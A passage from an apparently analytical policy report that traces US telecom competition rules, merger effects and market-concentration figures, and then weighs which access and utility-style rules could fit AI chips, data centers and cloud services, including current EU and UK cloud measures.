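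The purchase still needs the FCC's approval. When the FCC allowed Grain's purchase, it imposed strict conditions to make Grain use the spectrum rather than simply hold it. AT&T has warned the FCC that SpaceX could resell the licenses for a profit, according to TechRadar's *Starlink Mobile could hit 500 million users by 2030*. AT&T has an interest in stopping a new competitor, but the history of these licenses makes its warning hard to dismiss.

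SpaceX also needs a network on the ground, and the three carriers do not want to rent it one. T-Mobile has refused outright (Bonggolto, 2026, *T-Mobile tells SpaceX there's no room for an MVNO deal*). SpaceX has talked with EchoStar about buying Boost, which has leasing deals with AT&T and T-Mobile, but analysts doubt that those deals would pass to SpaceX (de Looper, 2026, *SpaceX's Boost Mobile talks still hinge on AT&T and T-Mobile*). The resale rule that expired in 2002 might have applied here.

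### Prices after the 2020 merger

The FCC's main evidence that three networks are enough is the consumer price index for wireless service, which fell 3.6 percent in the year to March 2026. T-Mobile's supporters can also point to its faster 5G network. T-Mobile used the extra capacity to start selling home internet service to millions of households, many of which had only one good wired choice.

Critics answer that prices had been falling before the merger too, sometimes much faster. The same index dropped by almost 13 percent in the year to April 2017, when four carriers were competing on unlimited plans. T-Mobile had promised regulators to keep offering the same or better plans for three years, and in 2024, after the promise expired, it raised prices on many older plans. Customers of AT&T and Verizon have sued T-Mobile, claiming that the merger let all three carriers charge more. In November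 2023 a federal judge in Chicago allowed the case to proceed, which required only that the claim be plausible.

The index is less informative than it looks because it adjusts for quality. If a $60 plan rises to $63 but statisticians judge it 10 percent better, the index falls by 4.5 percent even though the customer pays more. This also affects the comparison with 2017, since part of that drop came from counting unlimited data as an improvement. The merger also affected the whole country at once, which left no unaffected American customers for comparison.

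Other countries provide better comparisons. Christos Genakos, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven studied 33 countries from 2002 to 2014. They estimated that a typical merger from four carriers to three raised customers' bills by about 16 percent compared with no merger, and raised investment per carrier by about 19 percent. They found no clear change in the industry's total investment, because there were fewer carriers. These results are averages, and the technical case for the American merger was unusually good, but the results still make it likely that customers paid more than they would have without the merger, in return for T-Mobile's better network.

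Lawrence argued in 2024 that wireless shows how a market with high fixed costs can support several competitors. He counted Dish as a fourth network in many places and mentioned U.S. Cellular, a regional carrier, as a smaller survivor. Both have since stopped running mobile networks. T-Mobile bought U.S. Cellular's wireless operations in 2025, and AT&T and Verizon got approval to buy some of the regional carrier's spectrum. With three national networks, wireless is still not a natural monopoly, but the market seems to support fewer networks than he suggested.

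### What each tool needed to work

| Tool | What it needed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions of new licenses | Unused spectrum and winners who could pay to build | NextWave bid with money it did not have |
| Spectrum cap | A limit that grew with the supply of spectrum | The FCC dropped it |
| Reserved licenses | Limits on resale | The limits ended after six years |
| Roaming duty | A rival with its own network, and a fair price | It does not help a company that needs to rent everything |
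| Dish remedy | A license to condition, a buyer able to build, and a regulator willing to enforce | Dish built a network that few customers used |

Because Dish held spectrum licenses, the government could set deadlines and threaten to take the spectrum back, which gave it more power than it had over SBC's promise to enter new cities. The weak point was the buyer, because although Dish had spectrum and ambition, its television business was shrinking, it had never run a mobile network, and it was losing the customers who were supposed to pay for one.

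Enforcement could not make up for that. The maximum payment of $2.2 billion was small compared with the roughly $40 billion the spectrum later sold for, and the company no longer faced that payment once it met the coverage target. Neither extra time in 2024 nor the threat of revocation in 2025 produced a competitor. Revoking a license punishes the holder, but it creates competition only if another company is ready to build a network with the spectrum.

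SpaceX is in a stronger position than Dish was because it has more money and already has satellites in orbit. But it can use its new licenses for either satellite or ground service, so it may be able to meet its deadlines without building the kind of network that could take city customers from AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile.

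## What the telecom cases have in common, and how they are read

The main provisions addressed different advantages held by the incumbent, and the evidence linking them to their results is much stronger for some than for others.

| Provision | What it did | Advantage it touched | What followed | How firm the link is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnection | Made networks exchange calls | Network effects | Small networks could offer calls to everyone | Firm |
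| Number portability | Let customers keep their numbers | Switching costs | Lower prices where transfers were quick | Fairly firm |
| Leasing of telephone lines | Gave entrants the incumbent's network at regulated prices | Economies of scale | Rivals had about 29 million lines in 2004, over half of them UNE-P | Firm for the lines, disputed for investment |
| Long distance in exchange for open local networks | Rewarded Bell companies for cooperating | Control of the local bottleneck | Long-distance bills 8 to 11 percent lower | Fairly firm |
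| Higher radio limits | Let one company own many more stations | None | A quarter fewer owners in five years | Firm for ownership, weak for prices |
| End of the 1982 AT&T settlement | Left Bell mergers to case-by-case review | None | Seven Bell companies became three | Partial |
| Program access (1992) | Made cable companies sell their channels to rivals | Control of programming | Satellite companies grew | Fairly firm for regional sports, otherwise uncertain |
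| End of broadband sharing | Freed network owners from leasing to internet providers | None (it gave one back) | Two wired choices in most places | Firm for the loss of independent providers, disputed for investment |
| Spectrum auctions and cap | Licensed new carriers and limited their holdings | Scarce licenses | Six national carriers, then three after the cap ended | Firm for entry, partial for mergers |

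The links between laws and outcomes are clearest for things a law controls directly, such as who may own a station or lease a wire. Prices and investment also depended on technology and the business cycle, so we know more about who ended up competing than about how much customers gained.

### Noam's measurements

The broadest figures on concentration come from an economist at Columbia Business School. Noam (2006), in *Deregulation and Market Concentration*, followed company shares in 100 information industries from 1983 to about 2005. He calculated the HHI of each industry, then averaged the results, giving more weight to industries with more revenue:

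average HHI = Σ (industry's revenue ÷ total revenue) × industry's HHI

Averaging the HHIs of several industries is different from pooling the industries into one market before calculating the HHI. Suppose two industries have equal revenue and a different company monopolizes each. The average HHI is 10,000, but the pooled HHI is 5,000.

Average concentration in regulated telecom industries fell after the breakup of AT&T in 1984, reached a low around 1996 at roughly 1,800, the threshold for high concentration, and then rose. Concentration in regulated mass media started much lower and also rose after 1996. It mostly stayed flat in unregulated industries, except for internet businesses, which moved toward a few dominant firms.

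*Media Concentration in the United States* (Noam and Mutter, 2016) extended the figures to about 2013. Each number below is an HHI, with the year in brackets where it differs from the heading.

| Market | 1984 | 1996 | Mid-2000s | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, national | 20 | 75 | 546 (2004) | 600 (2011) |
| Pay television, national | 162 | 532 | 987 (2005) | 1,233 (2012) |
| Wired telephone, national | 1,633 | 1,049 | 2,191 (2006) | 1,395 (2012) |
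| Mobile, national | 341 | 602 | 2,067 (2006) | 2,636 (2013) |
| Broadband, national | n/a | 1,038 (1999) | 1,324 (2006) | 1,390 (2013) |
| Radio, local | 939 | 2,085 | 2,139 (2006) | 1,526 (2010) |
| All telecom, local | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,496 (2006) | 3,907 (2009–11) |
| Broadband, local | n/a | 4,708 (1999) | 4,190 (2006) | 3,171 (2013) |

Wired telephone is the clearest case of concentration falling before it rose. National broadband followed a similar path, with its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) dropping to 865 in 2002 before it climbed. Concentration in pay television never fell. Its HHI had already more than tripled by 1996, so the Act can't be the main reason for the trend. The trend changed most sharply at 1996 in national radio, where the HHI rose from 75 to 337 in four years.

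The rise in local radio concentration is harder to date. Berry and Waldfogel's *Mergers, Station Entry, and Programming Variety in Radio Broadcasting* found that the average HHI rose by almost 65 percent between 1993 and 1997 across 243 markets. In Noam and Mutter's sample of 30 markets, the HHI rose from 1,200 in 1992 to 2,085 in 1996 and 2,400 in 2002. Much of the increase therefore came by 1996. Part of it followed the FCC's own loosening of the rules in 1992, and part may have come in the first months of buying under the Act. The later decline was mostly in large cities. In small cities the HHI rose from 2,330 in 2002 to 2,470 in 2010, although the 2010 figures use audience ratings instead of revenue.

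For telecom as a whole, the average HHI fell from 2,145 in 1984 to 857 in 1996, then rose to 2,160 in 2013. The pooled figure went from 1,632 to 970 to 1,528 over the same years. So consolidation after 1996 undid most or all of the decline that followed AT&T's breakup, but the pooled figure stayed far below its pre-breakup level of 7,652 in 1983. These levels are lower than those in Noam's 2006 article, probably because that article counted local and long-distance service as separate industries.

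### Why the national and local figures disagree

National concentration in telecom rose while local concentration fell. Both happened because most of the large mergers joined companies in different places, and cable and mobile companies gave each household more suppliers. In mobile service, for example, the national HHI was only 341 in 1984, but no city had more than two cellular companies, so the local figure was at least 5,000. By 2013 the national HHI was 2,636, and most customers could choose among four carriers.

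The local figures depend heavily on which services count as rivals. Noam and Mutter left mobile phones out of the local market until after 1996 because calls were too expensive for everyday use at home, so some of the drop from 10,000 reflects when they began to count mobile service. In broadband, the local HHI fell from 4,066 in 2010 to 3,171 in 2013, mostly because they started counting smartphones as a substitute for a wired connection. Noam's earlier article put local telecommunications at about 3,500 in 2002, less than half the later figure for that year.

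Noam considered two explanations for the rise in concentration after 1996. The Act might have caused it by relaxing ownership limits, or it might have brought in so much competition that companies merged to escape it. In 2006 he saw little support for the first explanation outside radio and television. Networks cost a lot to build and little to run, so rivals tend to build too much and then cut prices until nobody makes money, which gives them a reason to merge.

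The purchases of AT&T and MCI fit this account better than the merger of SBC and Ameritech, which barely competed with each other. Noam also overlooked the end of the 1982 settlement, which had worked as an ownership limit on AT&T. Ten years later, he and Mutter gave more weight to policy, attributing rising media concentration partly to looser ownership limits and antitrust enforcement and partly to digital technology that required more capital.

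Internet search shows that technology can concentrate a market by itself. No ownership limit had ever applied to search, yet its HHI rose from 618 in 2001 to 5,506 in 2012 as Google gained market share.

### Four readings of the same record

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, sums up the thirty years as "scale won." In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he argues that the market favored size despite Congress's hopes for competition, partly because large firms could bundle services and use one to subsidize another. He concludes that competition policy needs constant vigilance.

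For AI, Wheeler proposes an independent agency that would start by requiring fair and nondiscriminatory access to essential inputs, including compute and models, subject to safety and national security. Oversight of safety, civil rights and consumer protection would follow, because officials can't audit systems they can't see or test. He is right that officials need access, but they can have it without competitors getting it too, just as bank examiners can inspect a bank's books without making the bank lend to its rivals.

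Nuechterlein and Shelanski take a narrower view of what went wrong. They argue that interconnection and number portability worked, but that asset sharing cost a great deal and achieved little, because entrants could profit by reselling the incumbent's network without inventing anything. They say companies with their own networks mattered more, and point out that the United States had about 16 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 1996 and nearly three times as many five years later. The share of homes with a landline has fallen from almost all in 1996 to about a quarter now.

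Those numbers are strong evidence that leasing did not end the Bell monopoly. But the companies that built networks also relied on access rules. A mobile phone that couldn't call landlines would have been a poor substitute for one, and cable companies won telephone customers more easily because those customers could keep their numbers. Nuechterlein and Shelanski support both the interconnection and number portability rules, so they do not oppose access rules in general. They disagree with Wheeler mainly about whether companies should have to share expensive inputs.

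Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blames the law's complexity. In the institute's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30, Part 2*, he calls the result "micromanaged, partial liberalization" and contrasts it with airline deregulation in the late 1970s, when Congress decided to abolish the regulator. He counts 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes in just three of the FCC's main orders on local competition. Wireless and fiber networks then made the effort irrelevant. Thierer (2026) testified that the FCC was still deleting rules about telegraphs and phone booths in 2025.

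In the R Street Institute's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30, Part 3*, Thierer credits the Act with overriding state and local barriers to entry. His complaint about complexity is fair for the leasing rules. His airline comparison is weaker, because an airline can move a plane to another route and a new airline doesn't need its rivals' planes to reach customers, while a new telephone company needed the incumbent to complete its calls. Thierer also groups interconnection with the leasing rules, although interconnection worked much better.

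Kimmelman and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They blame lax merger review, and they fault the Act's supporters for relaxing ownership limits before competition had arrived. They credit entrants with low prices and also with leading the way in selling DSL, developing internet telephony and handling orders electronically, which the incumbents then copied. Nuechterlein and Shelanski leave this out when they describe entrants as having no need to innovate, though many of these innovators used their own equipment and leased only part of the network.

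Mark Cooper, one of Kimmelman's coauthors, was research director of the Consumer Federation of America. In *The End of the End of Competition for Digital Access Service*, the federation wrote of local service that "deregulation took place, competition did not follow." It saw the sale of cable companies' spectrum to Verizon as the final failure of the Act. That was too pessimistic, because the cable companies later won many mobile customers through the resale rights in the same deals.

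### Where the four disagree

Much of the dispute is about what would have happened without the rules. Thierer and, to a lesser extent, Nuechterlein and Shelanski think cable and wireless companies would have overtaken the Bell companies anyway. Their view is plausible because the spectrum auctions came from an earlier law and the cable wires were mostly in place. It is much less plausible if cable and wireless companies had been denied interconnection, as the Bell companies had done to MCI.

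Kimmelman and colleagues' argument depends on a different counterfactual, in which officials blocked the mergers. Their best evidence is T-Mobile, which became a stronger competitor after the government stopped AT&T from buying it. Their case is weaker for the mergers between Bell companies, because the seven companies had stayed out of one another's territory and might well have continued to do so without the mergers.

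Assessments also depend on the baseline. Hazlett, writing for the Cato Institute in 2000, called the gains in competitiveness modest by some standards but impressive next to those from the cable laws of 1984 and 1992. Noam thinks Congress expected the decline in concentration before 1996 to continue, but much of that decline came from the breakup of one company, a one-time event.

People also disagree about how many networks are enough. A paper from Consumer Reports (2013), apparently written some years earlier, dismissed wireless and satellite as "niche products" that did not hold down the prices of the wired monopolies. This turned out to be wrong for telephone service but was closer to the truth for television, where satellite competition lowered cable prices by much less than a second wired network did.

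The price studies described earlier suggest that two networks are much better for customers than one, and that three or four are probably better still, but nobody has shown that the extra networks always pay for themselves.

Some of the disagreement is about values. AEI's essay collection *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026) contrasts Reed Hundt, who wants government to help steer new technology and spread its benefits, with Thierer and others, who see competition as a way to discover what customers want. A market with three profitable carriers and good service could satisfy Thierer's group but disappoint Hundt.

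### What an access rule seems to need

The cases point to five conditions, though they come from a small number of rules and from looking back at what worked.

The rule should apply at a stable interface, and the standard telephone jack is the best example. The Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that the leased elements, by contrast, existed "only deep within the bowels" of the network. Incumbents had to create new systems to lease them.

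The price should be easy to set. Under bill-and-keep and final-offer arbitration, regulators did not need the kind of cost estimate that TELRIC required. A wrong price also encourages abuse, as the fees for calls to internet providers did.

Breaches should be visible, and failed calls are easier to notice than poor handling of a rival's orders. Deadlines help because they turn a vague duty into one that outsiders can check.

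An access rule is useful when the owner of an input has a reason to refuse to sell it. If the owner would sell anyway, as was probably true for most national cable channels by the 2000s, the rule adds little besides paperwork. The input also has to be something rivals can't reasonably replace. In 1999, Justice Breyer warned against extending sharing from what is essential to what merely helps one competitor. He expected real competition to emerge "in the unshared, not the shared, portions of the enterprise."

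To build their own networks, entrants need enough time and a known date when cheap access will end. UNE-P had no such date. This condition doesn't apply to a company that already has its own network, as DirecTV did. Even with enough time, entrants also need customers, as Dish found.

A rule can succeed without meeting all five. Line leasing in Britain had a complicated interface and a regulated price, but it worked once BT's retail business had to use the same ordering systems as its rivals.

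## Chips, data centers and cloud services: who owns them and which access rules fit

Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and several of them rent chips to developers whose models compete with their own. The Bell companies had a similar conflict of interest when they connected MCI's calls. But a Bell company owned nearly every telephone wire in its cities, while the largest owner of AI compute has about a quarter of the world's supply, and that supply roughly tripled in 2025.

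### Owners and users

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It counts different chips in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Google owned about 5 million of them, and Meta owned roughly a tenth of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

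These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and outside analysts, and Epoch couldn't identify the owners of a significant minority of the chips. It also counts chips when the maker records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Epoch thinks only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025.

The companies that use the most compute often don't own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI lab 1 million and SpaceX's AI business 0.6 million. Together they used about 38 percent of the 16 million that may have been running. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

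*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes Nvidia as the dominant designer of these chips. Epoch AI finds that Google's lead in compute comes from chips it designs for itself. Amazon also designs its own chips. Nvidia depends on a few big buyers. According to Epoch AI, its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue.

### How concentrated the market is

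Google's 25 percent and Meta's 10 percent leave 36 percent for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If those three had equal shares, the five companies would contribute this much to the HHI:

25² + 10² + 3 × 12² = 625 + 100 + 432 = 1,157

If one of the three matched Google and another owned almost nothing, the figure would be about 1,470. The real figure is probably closer to the lower one, and the smaller owners would add little. Ownership of compute is therefore moderately concentrated by the Justice Department's thresholds.

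The result for cloud services is similar. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) gives Amazon Web Services (AWS) 28 percent of the world market, Microsoft's Azure 21 percent and Google Cloud 14 percent. Those shares give an HHI of at least 1,421. Ramzanali's older shares of 31, 24 and 11 percent give 1,658, so the market may have become slightly less concentrated as Google and the smaller providers grew. Ramzanali points out that three companies hold two thirds of the market, similar to the position in American home broadband (68 percent) and airlines (63 percent).

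National concentration figures can be much higher. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority estimates that Amazon and Microsoft each receive up to 40 percent of UK customers' spending on cloud services. At 40 percent each, the two companies alone would contribute 3,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI).

Unlike households buying telephone service, computing customers can buy from far away, so national figures can exaggerate the problem. A British company can rent chips in Texas unless the law requires it to keep its data at home or its users need very fast responses. The British market shares therefore reflect customers' choices more than the options they had when they started.

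An HHI for compute is calculated as if owners were independent, although Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. The cloud shares include ordinary storage and databases as well as AI. A developer that needs 100,000 connected chips next month also has far fewer possible suppliers than the index implies. Neither calculation covers chip design, where Nvidia almost certainly has more than 42.4 percent of the market, enough to push the HHI above 1,800 by itself.

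### Is any of this a bottleneck?

Anyone who trains a large model needs chips and a data center. They are a bottleneck only if a developer can't reasonably build its own and has to get them from a possible competitor.

Chip design is the hardest part to duplicate. Google and Amazon have designed their own chips, but few other companies could afford to. A developer can still buy from more than one designer, and Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Nvidia also has less reason than a Bell company to refuse small customers. Some of its largest buyers are designing chips to replace Nvidia's, so it gains from having other companies to sell to. However, Nvidia has its own cloud service and has invested in customers such as CoreWeave, which could give it a reason to favor those businesses over other buyers.

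Data centers are much easier to duplicate. xAI, an AI developer founded in 2023 and since bought by SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100 equivalents in two Memphis data centers by the end of 2025. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of one and part of the other to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it, and by late that year it needed only weeks.

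Large data center companies have lower costs, but the advantage seems modest at this size. Suppose a cloud company spends $2 billion a year on software, engineering and management however many chips it has, and each chip costs $10,000 a year to own and run. One company with 5 million chips spends $10,400 per chip. Two companies with 2.5 million each spend $10,800 per chip, or about 4 percent more. In the hypothetical town with 100,000 telephone lines, a second network raised the cost per line by 83 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a world market this large can support several suppliers when a town could not.

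Cloud services are harder to classify. A new customer can choose among many providers, but an existing customer has staff trained on one company's tools and software built to work with them. TechFinitive's *UK regulator says Microsoft and AWS monopoly damages cloud competition* reports that fewer than 1 percent of British customers change provider each year. Some of those who stay are presumably satisfied, and customers told the CMA that these services benefit them. But for a customer that would need two years to leave, the current provider is close to a bottleneck, even if the market as a whole is not.

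The shortage of chips is the best argument for treating compute as a bottleneck today. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Even if someone could build another data center in two years, that would do little to help a startup whose competitors have chips now.

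A shortage also makes it cheaper for a cloud company to discriminate. Suppose a startup wants to rent 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or about $1.46 million a month. Turning the startup away costs the company nearly all of that if it has spare chips, but nothing if another customer is waiting to rent the same chips at the same price. A cloud company in a shortage can therefore favor its partners without losing revenue, whereas a cable company that withheld a sports channel always gave up some fees.

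There is some evidence that cloud companies favor their partners. Ramzanali cites a January 2025 Federal Trade Commission report describing how one large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to supply a big AI partner. The report also found that cloud companies offered better prices to business partners, especially AI developers they had invested in.

On the other hand, Google rents large amounts of compute to Anthropic, whose models compete directly with Google's, and has also signed a cloud deal with OpenAI. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so its suppliers were clearly not withholding the compute it needed. But Anthropic is an enormous customer, and Google owns part of it. The cable cases suggest that small newcomers are the ones at risk, because the owner of an input loses little by refusing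 to supply them.

Compute may also become concentrated among its largest users. Epoch gives a deliberately simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's compute starts at 20 percent and grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. Smaller developers would then have more to fear from these two rivals' long-term contracts than from the cloud companies' own models.

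### Neoclouds and the entrants of 1996

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave look a little like the telephone entrants that leased the Bell companies' lines. They are small compared with the incumbents, and Ramzanali put CoreWeave's May 2025 market value at about a fortieth of a hyperscaler's. They also depend on Nvidia, which sells them chips, invests in them and has entered the cloud business itself.

Neoclouds buy their chips, while most of the telephone entrants leased the incumbent's equipment by the month. In that respect, neoclouds are closer to the firms that built their own networks. They don't depend on a regulated price, so a court or regulator can't destroy their business with a single decision, as the USTA II ruling did to UNE-P. But they also have no legal right to chips, so they rely on Nvidia wanting them as customers, much as the cable companies that now resell Verizon's wireless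 service relied on Verizon wanting their spectrum.

Neoclouds also bear a risk that the telephone entrants avoided. Hausman and Sidak saw a "free option" in the entrants' monthly leases, but in AI the large companies can hold that option. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. If a neocloud pays $30,000 for a chip and a two-year contract brings in $20,000 after running costs, it must still recover $10,000 from the next renter. If demand has fallen by then, Microsoft can decline to renew. Longer contracts or chips that keep their value would reduce this risk.

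CoreWeave's customers have included Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it gets a good part of its business from the companies it is supposed to compete with. Neoclouds are still valuable as extra capacity and as proof that newcomers can build, but this dependence makes them less convincing as independent competitors. An ownership figure that lists CoreWeave separately from Microsoft overstates the choice available to a customer who can reach CoreWeave's chips only through Azure.

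### Separation, neutrality and portability

Ramzanali has written the most detailed proposal for American cloud legislation, including sample text for a law. Its competition provisions closely follow telecom rules. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Issues in Science and Technology), his shorter essay on the same plan, cites the 1996 Act as the model for two of these provisions.

| Proposal | Telecom model | What would change | Main difficulty |
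|---|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Breakup of AT&T in 1984 | Cloud owners would have no AI models or applications to favor | The cloud market would stay just as concentrated |
| Neutrality | Common carriage | Rivals and partners would get the same terms | Someone must decide who gets scarce chips |
| Data portability | Number portability | Customers could take their data elsewhere quickly and free of charge | The software that uses the data still has to be rewritten |
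| Interoperability | Interconnection | Services on different clouds would work together | Standards must keep up with new products |

Under structural separation, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to sell their cloud businesses. This would remove most of their motive to discriminate, as it did for the Bell companies in long distance. It would also be a major divestiture, since AWS earns about 66 percent of Amazon's profits. Ramzanali argues that investors might still welcome it, because many would like to own a cloud company without also owning a grocery chain.

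Separation would not give customers another cloud provider. An independent AWS would still have 28 percent of the market, and the HHI would not change. Separation might also sacrifice some benefits of integration. Google designs its chips, data centers and models together. A separate cloud company and model developer would also each want a markup, a problem Crawford and colleagues found with cable channels.

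The neutrality rule would require cloud companies to serve all customers on reasonable terms and treat them equally. It would ban several current practices, including discounts for committing to spend a certain amount, exit fees, and tying cloud contracts to unrelated products. The ban on discounts is harder to justify than some of the others, because volume discounts are common in competitive industries. Forcing companies to publish uniform prices could also make it easier for three big sellers to match each other's prices.

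Equal treatment is also harder to define for chips than it was for telephone lines. BT's Openreach could treat rivals and BT's own retail business alike because each household had its own line, which went to whichever company the household chose. But DeepMind can't use a chip that Google rents to Anthropic. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. A regulator enforcing strict equality would have to decide whether half is fair, which means supervising how much research Google does. A narrower rule could work better, such as requiring a cloud company to fill outside customers' orders in the sequence they arrived, whether or not it has invested in those customers.

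Portability and interoperability avoid most of these problems, but they differ in value. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on cloud services and a rival would charge $10,000 less. The company stores 500,000 gigabytes, and its provider charges 5 cents per gigabyte to transfer data out. Moving everything costs $25,000 in fees, which the company recovers in two and a half months. If it must also spend $450,000 rewriting software, it needs almost four years to recover both costs, so abolishing the exit fee would barely affect its decision.

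The fee matters more to a customer that wants to use two clouds at once. If the same company keeps its data where it is and sends 200,000 gigabytes a month to the rival for processing, it pays $10,000 a month in fees, which cancels the whole saving. As with instant messaging, being able to use several services at once may help competition more than the right to leave one.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue more broadly for applying utility law to AI. They also consider industrial policy, publicly owned alternatives and cooperatives. A policy brief from Vanderbilt University (2023) drew three utility rules from the same research: separation, nondiscrimination and interoperability. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns that public money for semiconductors should not entrench only the existing chip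 companies.

In *AI as a Public Utility* (October 2026), Sitaraman returns to the question of which layers need such rules. He argues that utility law never followed a single blueprint and that the right tools depend on the industry. He describes a family resemblance, rather than a checklist, among the businesses it covered: they usually supplied an input to many other activities, sold services instead of goods, and had some feature that weakened competition, such as network effects or high switching costs.

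Cloud services resemble a public utility fairly closely because they are an input to almost everything and customers have trouble leaving. Chips are a poor match because buyers can resell them, and can keep using the ones they have if the supplier stops selling. The threat with chips is that a supplier will favor some buyers over others, which antitrust law or a nondiscrimination rule could address without regulating Nvidia as a utility. Resembling a utility is not enough reason to regulate a service, though. Long-distance telephone service had most of these features too, and competition worked there once the Bell companies had to connect competitors' calls.

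### Could a spectrum cap work for chips?

The FCC's original cap of 45 MHz was about a quarter of the spectrum that counted toward it. Google now has roughly a quarter of AI compute, so a cap at that level would restrain Google and leave the other companies free to grow.

A cap in absolute numbers would go out of date almost at once. If the world's stock of compute tripled to 20 million H100 equivalents in 2025, it was about 6.7 million at the end of 2024. A cap set then at a quarter of the total would have been about 1.7 million. A year later, that was just over 8 percent of the total, and Meta, with about 2.3 million, would have exceeded the cap with only about a tenth of the world's compute. A percentage cap would last longer, but nobody knows the total very precisely, while the FCC knew exactly how many megahertz it had licensed.

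The FCC could also enforce its cap easily because every carrier needed a license. Owning chips in the United States requires no license. Export controls already restrict which chips American companies can sell to China, so officials have some experience regulating sales, but a domestic limit would almost certainly need a new law. The limit would also have to cover rented compute, because a limit on ownership alone would not restrict OpenAI, which uses more compute than Meta owns for its main AI lab. Some data centers also belong to joint ventures, and it is hard to determine who controls them.

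A limit's effect on supply depends on what is scarce. If factories can't make enough chips, a limit on Google leaves more for everyone else, much as the spectrum cap did. If money or electricity is scarce, the limit may just mean that nobody builds the extra data center. A spectrum cap never had this drawback, because the frequencies existed no matter who held them.

Merger review is more practical but would flag few acquisitions. If Google bought a company with 4 percent of the world's compute, the HHI would rise by 200 but probably stay below 1,800. Regulators would have to object on other grounds, such as the loss of an independent supplier to small developers.

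### Rules already in force in Europe

The EU and the UK have gone further than the United States, mostly with rules on switching.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Applies to cloud contracts; providers may charge only their costs for switching | Switching charges end on January 12, 2027 |
| EU Digital Markets Act | AWS and Azure designated on December 8 | Full compliance within six months |
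| UK cloud measures | Voluntary steps by Amazon and Microsoft | Review in spring 2027 |
| UK inquiry into Microsoft's business software | Regulator proposes to designate Microsoft | Final decision by February 13, 2027 |

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, bans switching charges. The ban resembles bill-and-keep in telephony because regulators need no cost study to set a price of zero, and any customer can see a breach. Providers may still recover the money through other charges. Ramzanali mentions that Microsoft raised the price of Office licenses for customers who moved their data out of Azure.

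The Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on the largest platforms, called "gatekeepers," with fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. Cloud companies had escaped it because its usual test sets a threshold of 45 million monthly users, and individual cloud users are hard to count when most business comes from contracts with companies. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations that did not depend on that test. It concluded that AWS and Azure were the two largest providers in the EU, had led the market for nearly two decades and used proprietary features that made leaving difficult (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*).

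Kirkwood identifies two duties that clearly fit cloud services. Gatekeepers must let users switch between software services offered through their clouds, and they must provide continuous, real-time data portability. Few of the law's other provisions were written with cloud services in mind. A third investigation, into whether the law suits the industry, is still open. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to appeal and that Microsoft complains that the Commission left out Google Cloud.

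The British regulator, the CMA, took a softer approach. Its *Cloud services market investigation* ended in July 2025 with a recommendation to investigate whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special rules. In March 2026 the CMA's board accepted voluntary steps instead. Both companies agreed to waive data charges for at least 180 days when a customer switches, to lower them for customers using several clouds, and to connect their data centers directly to each other's and to Google's. Google considered its own 60-day free switching period long enough to cover the Data Act's various deadlines, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*.

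By October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped their fees for leaving and started linking their data centers to rivals', beginning with Google's. The CMA still wants customers to be able to manage logins across clouds and move their systems more easily, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026) reports that the CMA also sent developers a questionnaire, due on December 3. A full cloud investigation remains possible, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). The voluntary steps took months, while the EU's formal process took a year just to name the companies. However, the CMA said it remained to be seen how much the voluntary steps would help.

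The companies conceded least on software licensing. The CMA found that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of its business software than it charges customers on its own cloud. Deutsche Telekom did much the same when it charged rivals more for a telephone line than its own retail customers paid. The CMA reported no material progress on licensing in March and opened a separate investigation of Microsoft's business software in May. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would give Microsoft "strategic market status," which would let the regulator impose binding rules. Microsoft disagrees and says its products are open to others.

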